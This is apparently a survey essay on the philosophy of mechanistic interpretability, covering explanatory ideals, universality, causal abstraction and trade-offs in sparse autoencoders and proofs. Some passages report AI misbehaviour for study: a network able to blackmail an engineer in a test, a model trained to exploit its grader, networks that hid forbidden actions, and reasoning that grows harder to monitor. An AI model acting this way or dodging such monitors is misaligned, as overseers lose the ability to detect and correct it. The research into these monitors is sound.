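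In these cases nobody knows what the network "believed", so the researchers couldn't calculate the measure's accuracy and instead changed things that ought to change the belief. When they rewrote prompts to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations they tried. When they steered the network towards or away from the idea of being tested, the measure rose or fell accordingly. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something relevant, but not that its absolute level is meaningful. On a test where the network could blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the rate at which the network openly mentioned a test.

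### How a fluent reading can be wrong

The explanations often contain false statements about the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions improved. Anyone can check these claims against the text, but claims about what the network is planning can't be checked this way, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not measure how often those are false.

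A subtler error would be for the verbalizer to add its own inferences. Suppose an activation encodes only "vodka" and "sad". A verbalizer with broad knowledge of the world might write that the network represents the user as Russian, even though the network may never have inferred this. A linear probe has much less capacity for this error because it only computes a weighted sum. In the Russian case, the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" and the network still answered in Russian, which makes this error unlikely there.

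Questions make the problem worse because they suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10 percent. In one case, an oracle confidently explained a response to a request about electronic locks with a made-up story about memorable brand names. A network may also contain information that it can't express in words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, in which case a blank reading would not rule one out.

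### What a reliable black box lets people understand

Even if all these errors became rare, a model might not reveal how its subject works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this is true even of a perfectly reliable model. They discuss scientists who train a network on some phenomenon, explain the network, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. These scientists rely on the network's predictions matching the phenomenon's outcomes and the explanation matching the network. Neither match involves comparing the network's inner structure with the phenomenon's.

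They support this with three cases. In the first, networks trained to detect a lung infection from X-rays relied partly on the markers that show left and right, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. In the second, the misleading feature accompanies the disease in every population anyone can test, so more testing never exposes it. One would have to create an example of a patient who has one without the other, for instance by editing an image. In the third, the network is right about every possible input. Another network could give the same outputs through different internal steps, so being right doesn't show that the network's steps match the process in nature.

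The same argument applies when the phenomenon is a language model and the scientist's network is a monitor. A deception probe trained on networks that researchers instructed to lie might detect the instruction rather than the deception, and researchers would never discover this from more examples of the same kind. They are better placed than radiologists, because they can edit a network's activations to create a case that distinguishes the two. But they still need some independent idea of which edit changes the intent without changing the instruction.

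Oh and Jin do not object to prediction. They accept that someone can be justified in believing a reliable output without knowing why it is right, and that may be enough for an alarm. They also accept that an opaque model can supply hypotheses, provided that other evidence supports them. The Russian case fits this well, since the explanations suggested that the network was relying on the user's native language and the training data supported this.

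### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done much to establish full reverse engineering as a goal, announced that it had also changed direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying how networks work at other levels of abstraction.

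Reading what a network writes is becoming a less dependable way to supervise it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Networks have also attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people want to know why. Lindsey reports that a full account of a network's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is working well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it. These monitors already run on deployed systems, though he doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

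### Whether maxout is the right description

Both studies scored methods in a way that favours maxout. Smith and colleagues ranked methods by how well they detected harmful requests, and the more readable method did worse. Karvonen and colleagues ranked theirs by correct answers, and gave up describing the mechanism to get more of them. Neither group marked a method down for failing to explain how the network works.

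The aims fit less well, because much of this work is meant to change what networks do. Weisberg's five ideals are standards for ranking descriptions, and a steering direction isn't a description, so the practical aim of control lies outside all of them. One can describe a direction's effect, as in "adding this direction makes the network more polite", and score that claim for accuracy. But "adding this direction does nothing" could be just as accurate about a useless direction, so maxout would give no reason to prefer the useful one.

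Methods also rank differently on detection and control. The single neurons that Shone and Dunlap tested were usually worse detectors than trained classifiers, but they steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap examined for making a network forget dangerous knowledge about computer security appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who tested only whether the network gave wrong answers would have counted these methods as successes.

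Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran causal checks on the explanations. To test the interpretation that Opus 4.6, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, planned the rhyme "rabbit" in advance, they edited the explanation to mention a mouse, converted both versions to activations and steered the network with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though it worked only about half the time. In a separate case, the network reported the correct sum, 491, instead of the 492 returned by a rigged calculator. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and the researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph.

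A follower of maxout could approve of such checks, but only as a means to accuracy. A monitor that responds to the real cause is more likely to stay accurate when conditions change, so checking causes helps avoid failures like the one with the X-ray markers. This view seems to fit Smith and colleagues, who hoped that readable concepts would generalize better and lost interest when they didn't.

Maxout doesn't fit the investigations. In another test, agents had to audit a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. Its odd behaviours included adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with a natural language autoencoder were better at finding the root cause these behaviours shared, even without access to the training data, but they didn't find significantly more of the behaviours themselves. The researchers counted this as a clear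 gain because finding the root cause was their main measure of success. By that measure, a tool that only predicted when the model would recommend chocolate would have failed, even if its predictions were perfect. Lindsey's investigations of real incidents also look for root causes, which is the aim of the 1-causal ideal.

So maxout describes the monitors and most of the scoring, but it describes either program as a whole poorly. Researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic want accurate alarms, but they also want to know what caused an alarm and how to stop it.

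## Generality: explanations that hold across networks

Companies replace their language models every few months, so someone who learns what set off an alarm in one network soon has to ask whether the next one works the same way. Under the generality ideal, a description is better the more targets it fits, so an explanation that holds for both networks is better than one that holds only for the first.

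### Actual and possible targets

A description's a-generality is the number of actual targets it applies to, and its p-generality is the number of possible targets. A formula for population growth has high a-generality if many living populations follow it. Its p-generality also depends on populations that died out and species that may never evolve. Nobody can count the possible targets, so we ask whether one description covers everything its rival does and more.

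Fisher thought biologists needed P-generality. He remarked that a biologist who wants to understand why there are always two sexes has to work out how a species with three would reproduce, though a practical biologist has no reason to. Weisberg uses this remark to show how describing something that doesn't exist can help explain something that does. For instance, if species with three sexes would breed too rarely to survive, that would partly explain why nobody has found one.

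Weisberg also warns that a description may be general only because it contains little information. The exponential growth formula, in which a population grows in proportion to its size, applies to every population, since they all have a growth rate. But Elliott-Graves points out in *What are General Models About?* that it applies well only to bacteria in a laboratory, and only for a while. Similarly, "the network predicts the next token from the earlier ones" is true of most language models but doesn't help anyone understand them.

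### General and generic descriptions

Elliott-Graves separates general descriptions from generic ones. Ecologists use the logistic growth formula as a general description:

growth rate of the population = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

Here *N* is the size of the population, *r* is its maximum growth rate and *K* is the number of organisms the environment can support. Early advocates applied the equation to the people of New York, New Jersey and Connecticut, and to laboratory fruit flies, to learn about each of these populations.

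Schelling's checkerboard model is generic, because he wasn't describing any particular city. It has high p-generality, but Elliott-Graves doesn't think its value depends on that, and too much p-generality can be a bad sign. When other researchers ran versions in which the agents preferred neighbours unlike themselves, segregation still appeared, so something in the model's setup may have been producing it.

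The main danger is treating a generic description as a general one. Weisberg put the output of a Schelling model next to a map of Philadelphia because both had the same degree of segregation. Elliott-Graves objects that this doesn't show that mild preferences segregated Philadelphia, since sociologists have documented government policies that deliberately segregated it. Interpretability researchers risk making a similar mistake with the toy superposition networks, which are also generic.

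### The universality hypothesis

Most claims of generality in interpretability depend on the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data learn the same features and circuits. If it is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and consult it for each new network. If it is mostly false, they would have to study each network from scratch, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says that efforts to understand large language models would then be practically doomed.

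Trott (2025) considers the possibility that automated tools will quickly find the circuits in each new network, in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Researchers could then manage without universality, though they would have little basis for claims about networks they hadn't examined.

It is also unclear when two circuits count as the same. Trott lists five ways they can correspond: they may do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to the same kinds of parts, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights. Trott thinks only the first is strictly necessary. Barez and colleagues draw a coarser distinction between weak universality, in which networks converge on the same algorithms, and strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge.

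### Induction heads

The standard example of a universal circuit contains an induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms" again, and each word is one token. At "Okafor", a head in an earlier layer records that the previous token was "Ms". At the second "Ms", the induction head attends to the token with that record, "Okafor", and raises its score as the next word.

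In 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported such heads in transformers of many sizes. The heads formed suddenly, early in training, at about the same time as a bump in the loss curve. The networks also became much better at in-context learning, which the researchers measured as how much better a network predicted tokens late in a text than tokens near the beginning.

Induction heads could have formed at the same time as in-context learning improved by coincidence, but they normally require two attention layers, and one-layer networks didn't show the same improvement. The researchers then altered the architecture so that each token's signal included some information about the token before it. This allowed one-layer networks to form induction heads, and their in-context learning improved in the same way. This is good causal evidence for small networks, but the evidence for large ones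 was mostly correlational, and Trott notes that researchers still debate how directly induction heads contribute to in-context learning.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* reports that later researchers controlled parts of a network during training and traced the sudden change to three sub-circuits that each developed gradually. Gradual improvement in the parts could cause a sharp improvement in the whole. If a mechanism needs three independent parts and each works half the time, the mechanism works an eighth of the time. Once each part works 90 percent of the time, the mechanism works 73 percent of the time.

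Induction heads are a favourable case for universality. Trott points out that they operate directly on sequences of tokens and are plainly useful for predicting the next token, so we would expect them to help almost any language model. A circuit for deceiving an evaluator may not be so widely useful.

Trott tested an even simpler case, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The test used Pythia, a family of open language models released with snapshots from training. Trott took four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and nine versions of each size with different random seeds, then measured how strongly each head attended to the previous token in ordinary English stories.

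These heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and a single curve explained 95 percent of the variance in their development across the networks. In larger networks they appeared slightly earlier and became stronger. Their position was much less consistent. In the smallest networks, for example, they were sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4. So a researcher could predict fairly well when such a head would form, but would still have to search for it. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, and all the networks were trained on the same data.

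### Networks trained on group operations

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai and colleagues tested universality on a family of mathematical tasks, each based on a group. A group is a set of items with a rule for combining any two of them, subject to a few conditions. The remainders in the modular addition study form a group under addition. The six ways of rearranging three cards form another, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

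Mathematicians can represent each item *a* in a group by a table of numbers, *R*(*a*), so that multiplying the tables matches combining the items. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks used this fact. Given *a* and *b*, a network scores each candidate answer *c* by

trace of *R*(*a*) *R*(*b*) *R*(inverse of *c*)

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the table's main diagonal. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer, because the three tables then cancel out. For modular addition the tables are rotations, and the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is twice the score that Nanda and colleagues had found.

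By Barez and colleagues' definitions, the result supports weak universality but not strong universality. The algorithm describes the whole family of circuits the networks learned, across several groups and architectures. But a group usually has several such representations, and which ones a network used, and in what order it learned them, varied arbitrarily between training runs. Someone who knew the algorithm would understand a new network's method in advance, but would have to examine that network to know which parts to ablate.

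### Where universality stands

Another group of researchers reported in 2023 that networks trained on the same modular addition problems had learned entirely different circuits. If that can happen on so small a task, a language model might contain many unrelated circuits for each of its abilities. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) challenges the 2023 interpretation. It reports that the signals entering the neurons have equivalent geometry and topology in the supposedly different networks. The earlier researchers may therefore have mistaken one mechanism for two, and the hypothesis may still be true.

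Something similar may be true of features in language models. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), networks trained from different random seeds learn features that point in different directions but match after a rotation. For example, one network might store "plural" along (1, 0) and "past tense" along (0, 1), while another stores them along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The two pairs have no direction in common, but a single rotation turns the first pair into the second.

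Testing this takes at least three features, because some rotation or reflection will always match one pair of perpendicular directions to another. If the first network stores a third feature, "question", along (0.8, 0.6), the second should store it along (0, 1) under the same rotation. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, a rotation can be adjusted in far more ways, so researchers need to test it on many features they didn't use to choose it.

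The evidence in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* comes from a two-layer toy transformer and a Pythia network with 70 million weights. If the result holds more widely, probes and steering directions should transfer between networks once someone has found the rotation, while tools that depend on individual weights should transfer less well. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out particular axes, so rotating the axes leaves the computation unchanged. This is another reason to expect rotated copies there. Axes do matter for neurons, because each neuron has its own nonlinear step.

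In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues judge that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support weak universality. Strong universality has less support, and the evidence for it comes mostly from measurements of how similar two networks' representations are, which recent studies have found fragile. If only the weak version is true, even a complete account of one network may not carry over to others.

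### Causal abstraction

Claiming that two networks run the same algorithm requires a definition of running an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base theirs on causal abstraction. One of their examples is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither.

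Checking whether a network runs a particular algorithm for this takes three steps:

1. Write down a simpler causal description. Let *B*₁ be 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, and let *B*₂ do the same for the second pair. The answer is yes if *B*₁ = *B*₂.
2. Choose a mapping from the network's internal states to *B*₁, *B*₂ and the answer.
3. Change a state in the network and the corresponding variable in the simpler description, and let both run. The results have to agree for every such change.

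Here is a network simplified from theirs, with each picture coded as 0 or 1:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

*y* = |*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄|

The network's answer is yes if *y* is 0. For the mapping, let *B*₁ be 1 when *h*₁ = *h*₂, and let *B*₂ be 1 when *h*₃ = *h*₄. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't. The four *h* values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so *y* is 1 and the answer is no. If we set *h*₃ and *h*₄ to 0, their values on an input whose second pair matches, *y* becomes 0 and the answer becomes yes. Changing *B*₂ from 0 to 1 in the simpler description also changes the answer to yes.

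A different network might record whether the first pair matches but never use that record, instead computing its answer from all four pictures at once. Its answers could all be correct, but changing the record would not affect them, so the network would fail the test under this sort of mapping.

The test's result depends largely on the choice of mapping. Researchers who studied a trained network on this task couldn't find groups of neurons that corresponded to *B*₁ and *B*₂, but they found the algorithm after rotating the coordinates of a layer. A rotation is a modest change, but if any mapping is allowed, a theorem from 2025 shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Even the network that ignores its own record would pass if "changing *B*₁" could include rewiring other parts. An algorithm would then fit many networks only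 because fitting it would reveal so little about them, and Weisberg warns about generality gained this way.

Geiger and colleagues don't think this makes causal abstraction useless. If the only aim is to explain a fixed set of inputs and outputs, they find it hard to see what more one could demand. They argue that generalization and prediction show the value of such an explanation. For example, a child who really uses the algorithm on pictures of faces should also be able to use it on arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. In a related experiment on language models, locating causal variables with only linear mappings helped predict how the models would behave on new versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency. The hope is that a simple mapping finds variables the network uses, so they should still work on unfamiliar inputs.

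This is generalization across inputs to one network, which differs from generality across networks. But the two are connected, because a single causal description can hold for many networks, with a different mapping for each. The description's a-generality is then the number of existing networks for which someone could find an acceptable mapping.

### Comparing networks without interpreting them

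Sun and Toneva have a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first stating what it is. They make variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit for the task, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. Then they ask whether two variants of the first network have more similar activations than a variant of the first and one of the second. They repeat the comparison with the roles reversed. If the networks share an interpretation, the outcome should be like a coin toss. The score is

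1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

where *n* is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and *s* is how often the variants of the same network are more similar. If this happens every time, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0. If it happens half the time, the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva used the hand-built networks for checking lists to test the method's calibration. They also tried the method on the task of choosing the right name, using GPT-2 and Pythia networks with 85 million to 2.9 billion weights. Earlier researchers had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task, while Pythia networks of all sizes use a different one. The scores agreed with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of networks from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

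In their last test, they compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts various kinds of tokens. The score was 0.48 for tokens in general and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend more on grammar. This evidence is weaker because nobody knows the right answer and 0.48 is a high baseline.

If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small network and apply what they learn to a larger one. They would still need to know which parts of the larger network belong to the circuit, so the method would save them only the work of interpreting those parts. The name task also shows a limit on universality. The explanation that Wang and colleagues gave for GPT-2 small seems to extend to GPT-2 medium but not to Pythia, though all are transformers trained to predict text.

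### Networks that nobody has built

Most of this work seeks a-generality, since researchers look for the same features and circuits in networks that already exist. Trott points out that those networks aren't a representative sample of possible networks, because their developers built them for particular commercial or scientific purposes. Finding a circuit in all of them is a good reason to expect it in a slightly larger network of the same design, but a much weaker reason to expect it in one with a new architecture or a new kind of training.

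Few programs seem to seek p-generality. The study of group operations comes closest, because its algorithm applies to any finite group, including groups that nobody has used to train a network. Another candidate is the "learning mechanics" that *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes. Part of it would explain how and why mechanisms form during training, and if successful, it could presumably predict which mechanisms a new design would produce. Its supporters don't describe their aim as p-generality, and for language models the theory is still mostly a proposal.

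The early work on induction heads gives a small example of the value of p-generality. The argument that the mechanism needs two attention layers covers any transformer of the standard design, including those nobody has trained. It depends on a stated condition, that a token's signal carries no information about the previous token until an earlier layer adds it. When the researchers removed that condition, one-layer networks formed induction heads, as one would expect from the argument. Even a long list of networks that contain induction heads would not have supported that prediction.

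The possible networks that matter most to a safety team are the few that a company might build next. If a deception probe has worked on ten networks from one family, trying it on the eleventh is reasonable. But if the eleventh no longer uses attention, the team needs to know why the probe worked on the first ten.

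## Whether the ideals can be pursued together

A safety team would like one explanation that leaves nothing out, is short enough to read, predicts accurately and still holds for the next network. Some of these demands conflict by definition, while others just take more resources to meet together. Researchers can't always tell which kind of conflict they have run into.

### Four ways for ideals to conflict

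In *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building* (2009), John Matthewson and Weisberg distinguish four ways in which improving a description in one respect can conflict with improving it in another. Under simple attenuation, improving one makes it harder to improve the other, but enough effort can still improve both. In a strict trade-off, every gain in one requires a loss in the other. In an increase trade-off, the two can't increase together, though one may increase while the other stays the same. In a Levins trade-off, named after the ecologist Richard Levins, both can increase together for a while, but no description can maximize both.

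Suppose that each pair below gives a description's scores on two ideals, and that nobody could build any other descriptions.

| Relationship | Possible descriptions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attenuation | (2, 2), (8, 2), (8, 8) | (8, 8) is possible but takes a year, while (8, 2) takes a month |
| Strict trade-off | (2, 8), (5, 5), (8, 2) | Every gain costs something |
| Increase trade-off | (2, 8), (5, 8), (8, 4) | The first score can rise from 2 to 5 for free, but no change raises both |
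| Levins trade-off | (2, 2), (5, 5), (4, 8), (8, 4) | Going from (2, 2) to (5, 5) raises both, but nothing scores 8 on both |

Matthewson and Weisberg applied these definitions to generality and precision, where precision means how narrowly a description specifies its parameters. Suppose the rule about networks with one large weight first allows that weight to be anywhere from 6 to 20, and then only from 9 to 11. Every network that fits the narrow version also fits the wide one, but many possible networks fit only the wide one, so p-generality must fall. This makes the trade-off between precision and p-generality strict. A-generality may stay the same, since the large weight might be 10 in every existing network of this kind. But it can't rise, so precision and a-generality have an increase trade-off. Both trade-offs apply to narrowing a single description. Replacing the rule with a different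 one may increase both precision and generality.

Some of Weisberg's five ideals conflict more obviously. A single description can satisfy both completeness and the 1-causal ideal only if every part of the network is a primary cause. Completeness and simplicity have at least a Levins trade-off because, in any network of interest, the shortest description that roughly fits the behaviour will omit something. A complete description also gives exact outputs, so completeness and maxout don't conflict in this way, though they do compete for researchers' time.

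### Sparsity and reconstruction

Researchers have long judged sparse autoencoders mainly by the trade-off between the number of active dictionary entries and the reconstruction error. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports both measures for two methods on a toy network with 32 features and 8 dimensions. The standard method penalizes total activity, with a weight λ on the penalty. The other, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the most active entries and sets the rest to zero.

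| Method | Active entries | Reconstruction error | Recovery of true features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 0.15 |
| Standard, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 0.23 |
| Standard, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |

With the standard method, each rise in λ reduced the number of active entries but increased the error. This trade-off was a limit of that method, because TopK used fewer active entries than the first version and had a tenth of its error.

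Researchers have kept improving on such limits in real language models. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better reconstruction at the same sparsity for two networks, three dictionary sizes and four levels of sparsity. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin and Townsend, 2026) reports a similar improvement on three networks from training the function that sets how active each entry is, which added only 20 numbers to each autoencoder. Further improvement is probably possible, because an ordinary autoencoder chooses its entries in one quick calculation. *Corrected Block Sparse Spectral Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work that found a gap between this shortcut and more accurate methods.

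Taken alone, the two goals don't have a Levins trade-off. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely large dictionary could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active entry. It would get the best possible score on both measures but explain nothing. The goals conflict only if researchers limit the dictionary's size or require its entries to mean something.

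Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, add the second requirement. In their toy setting, each activation is a sum of concepts at right angles to one another. If every dictionary entry stands for exactly one concept, then

average number of active entries + average squared error = average number of concepts present

With four concepts, each present a fifth of the time, the right-hand side is 0.8. A dictionary that covers all four has 0.8 active entries on average and no error. Leaving out one concept reduces the active entries to 0.6 and raises the error to 0.2. This is a strict trade-off, and no training method could remove it as long as the assumptions hold.

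A dictionary can escape the equation by mixing concepts. Suppose "red" and "circle" each occur half of the time, and always together. Separate entries for them require one active entry on average, while a single "red circle" entry requires half of one. Neither dictionary makes any errors, so ordinary training favours the mixed entry. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that how much an optimal dictionary mixes concepts depends on how often the concepts occur together in the data.

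A better score on sparsity and reconstruction may therefore not improve understanding. In the toy comparison, TopK recovered the true features about as badly as the standard method, despite its much smaller error. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that TopK explained more of the variance than a rival method but relied on a few highly redundant features. In *SAEBench*, which covers more than 200 sparse autoencoders, one design did slightly worse on the usual measures but was much better at keeping separate concepts apart. The alternative measures have problems too. Mencattini and colleagues tested the common ways of scoring whether an entry has a single meaning, and none clearly passed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) warns that noisy measures can lead researchers to pursue changes that only look like improvements.

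### Proofs about a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a similar balance under a much stricter standard of accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with one attention head and no neurons. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

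They had learned a simple method. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the number one below it, and it copies whatever it attends to. If the largest number is 23 and the next largest is 20, the 23 gets about 41 times as much attention.

The researchers used this understanding to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The most obvious proof runs the network on every sequence, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding. A shorter proof has to cover many sequences at once and assume the worst about anything the explanation doesn't specify. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablation, but with the replacement values that would lower the network's accuracy the most.

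| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 0.9992 |
| Separate the paths through the network and ignore the order of the numbers | 34 million | 0.953 |
| Also use how attention depends on a number's size | 2 million | 0.702 |
| The same, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2 million | 0.349 |

The trick in the last two rows can raise the minimum score that a proof guarantees. Suppose a score is the sum of two quantities that both depend on *y*. They are 0 and 10 when *y* is 1, and 10 and 0 when *y* is 2, so the sum is always 10. A proof that takes the lowest value of each quantity separately can guarantee only 0. If researchers know that the second quantity depends mainly on *y*, they can add its average for each *y* to the first quantity before taking the minimum, which here gives the full 10.

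Gross and colleagues report a clear trade-off between the length of a proof and the tightness of its guarantee, but it isn't strict, because the trick doubled the guarantee with a proof of about the same length. Proofs of the same kind also gave tighter guarantees for networks that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely. A Levins trade-off does hold, though rather trivially. The shortest possible proof is empty and guarantees nothing, so no useful proof can be both the shortest and the tightest. Between the extremes, the tightness that a proof of a given length can achieve depends a lot on what the researchers know about the network.

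In later work, a better explanation improved both accuracy and brevity. *Evaluating Explanations* describes two inconsistent accounts of one network, which came from research on group operations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned earlier explanations and a new one into proofs, and the new one gave tighter guarantees from shorter proofs. Someone can therefore prefer it without deciding how much accuracy to give up for brevity. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to a layer of neurons. The aim was to prove what the layer does without running it on every input, using an amount of computation that grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

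Noise is harder to deal with. If 100 errors of 0.01 have random signs, they usually add up to about 0.1, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the transformer's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. If so, some of the conflict between short proofs and tight guarantees is permanent.

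*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to construct such proofs from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers many layers at once, so that researchers needn't write each proof by hand. The guarantees are still worthless for a whole language model, though not for some single layers. The proofs are tighter when one feature dominates the input to each neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature supplied 30 percent of that input on average. An extra training penalty raised its share to 60 percent with essentially no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Beyond that, tighter proofs did conflict with accuracy, and raising the share to 92 percent increased error by 25 percent.

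This fits a picture that Levins (1993) used to explain trade-offs in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*. He drew the models that are possible "at a particular time" as a region on a graph with one criterion on each axis. Almost any change to a poor model, deep inside the region, improves it on both criteria. At the boundary, a gain on one criterion requires a loss on the other. The boundary can move over time, so a plot of the best current results can't show that two ideals conflict in principle. Showing that requires an argument that also covers methods nobody has invented, like the one about narrowing a description or the equation for single-concept dictionaries.

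Levins would still put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a single model could be best in every respect. He asks why anyone would stop adding terms to a model if doing so always made it better by all criteria. His argument gives researchers good reason to expect trade-offs when they plan this year's work, but weaker reason to stop looking for a better method.

### Several partial explanations

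If no single explanation is best at everything, researchers can build several. Levins gave two arguments for doing so. First, different problems call for different sacrifices, and in the 1960s he found biologists giving up generality, realism or precision depending on what they wanted to know. Second, he thought a conclusion was more reliable if several models supported it. Weisberg's multiple-models idealization develops the first argument. Scientists who practise it don't expect to merge their models into one later.

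Interpretability researchers have reasons of both kinds. A company can use a probe as an alarm and then an attribution graph to investigate what set it off. In the rigged calculator case, an attribution graph confirmed what a natural language autoencoder had suggested. The two tools distort the network in different ways, so they are less likely to produce the same error than two graphs from the same transcoder.

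Goldsby, in *The “Structure” of the “Strategy”*, argues that a trade-off between generality and precision can't support one of Levins's two arguments. The argument from agreement between models seems the more vulnerable. A rule about weights from 9 to 11 is a special case of the rule about weights from 6 to 20, so whatever follows from the wide rule also follows from the narrow one, and their agreement adds no evidence. Agreement counts as evidence only if the models have different flaws, and a trade-off doesn't ensure that they do.

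Walmsley, in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, objects that Weisberg's category of multi-model idealization misdescribes the groups of models that climate scientists use, and that it isn't a kind of idealization at all. The objection has some merit, since building a second model doesn't distort anything. The distortions are in the individual models, and each still needs its own defence. If a deception probe detects the instruction to lie rather than deception, a good circuit for some other behaviour doesn't improve the probe.

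Conflicts can also come from limits on data, measuring tools and other resources, which Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, thinks have received too little attention from philosophers. He examines the tension between making a model testable with the data scientists have and making it widely applicable, and considers it a case of attenuation, with no strict limit. Gross and colleagues faced the same tension. They chose sequences of four numbers because those were the longest they could feasibly check exhaustively. By their formula, adding a fifth number would have required about 80 times as much computation. They could compare every proof with the exact answer only because the network was so small, but its size also means the results provide little evidence about large language models.

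In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and the mechanisms at one level contain smaller ones at the next, but no single level is the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given context. This is convincing for descriptions at different levels, which can all be true together, but less convincing for rival descriptions at the same level. For example, the two accounts of the group-operation network proposed incompatible mechanisms, which couldn't both be right even if the accounts had different purposes.

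### Ideals or tractability

Ambitious researchers want a full account of how networks work, while pragmatic researchers want progress on specific safety problems. The two groups may hold different ideals, or they may agree about what the best explanation would be and disagree about whether anyone can produce it in time. Asking pragmatists whether they would want the full account if it were easy to produce would help distinguish these two possibilities.

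Some of their reasons are clearly about tractability, such as Nanda's loss of confidence in the ambitious vision and Lindsey's remark that a full account has proved difficult. People who thought a full account was the wrong goal would have less reason to mention how hard it is to reach. But Barez and colleagues describe pragmatists as thinking that full understanding is unnecessary, and that reason would still apply if full understanding were easier to achieve.

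The answer also depends on whether a full account would be easy to use, since even one that took no effort to produce might be too long. Suppose AI agents could write the account and reliably answer questions from it. Pragmatists would surely accept it, since it would let them answer all the questions they use probes to answer and many more. This wouldn't show that they hold the completeness ideal, because people can want a full account for its usefulness without treating completeness as the standard for a good explanation.

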